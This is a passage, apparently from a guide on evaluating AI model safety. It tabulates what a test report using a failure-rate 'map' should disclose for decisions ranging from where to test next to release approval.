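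Any report that includes a map should name the tested model version, system prompt, settings, judge and dates. It should also describe the pool of prompts and give the results of every check, including those that failed. The table lists what else to disclose for each decision.

| Decision | Can a validated map support it? | What the report should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Where to test next | Yes, even if the variances are only roughly right | The selection rule, and the share of tests chosen at random |
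| A region's average failure rate | Yes, if the hold-outs match the region and most of its prompts are inside the area of applicability | The interval, the number of tests in the region and the result from those tests alone |
| Reducing tests in a covered region | Only where failures would do little harm, and after paraphrase probes | The coverage threshold, the probe results and the smallest planted failure that the map reliably flagged |
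| The failure rate of one untested prompt | Rarely, because wording can matter so much | The nugget, the distance to the nearest test and a recommendation to test the prompt itself |
| The worst prompt an attacker could find | No | The effort spent on attacks, and the worst failure found |
| Whether an updated model is still safe | Not without new tests | Which old tests the evaluator repeated, and how the results changed |
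| Release approval | Not by itself, though it can show where evidence is missing | The random-sample bound, the attack results, the uncovered high-severity regions and who accepted the remaining risk |
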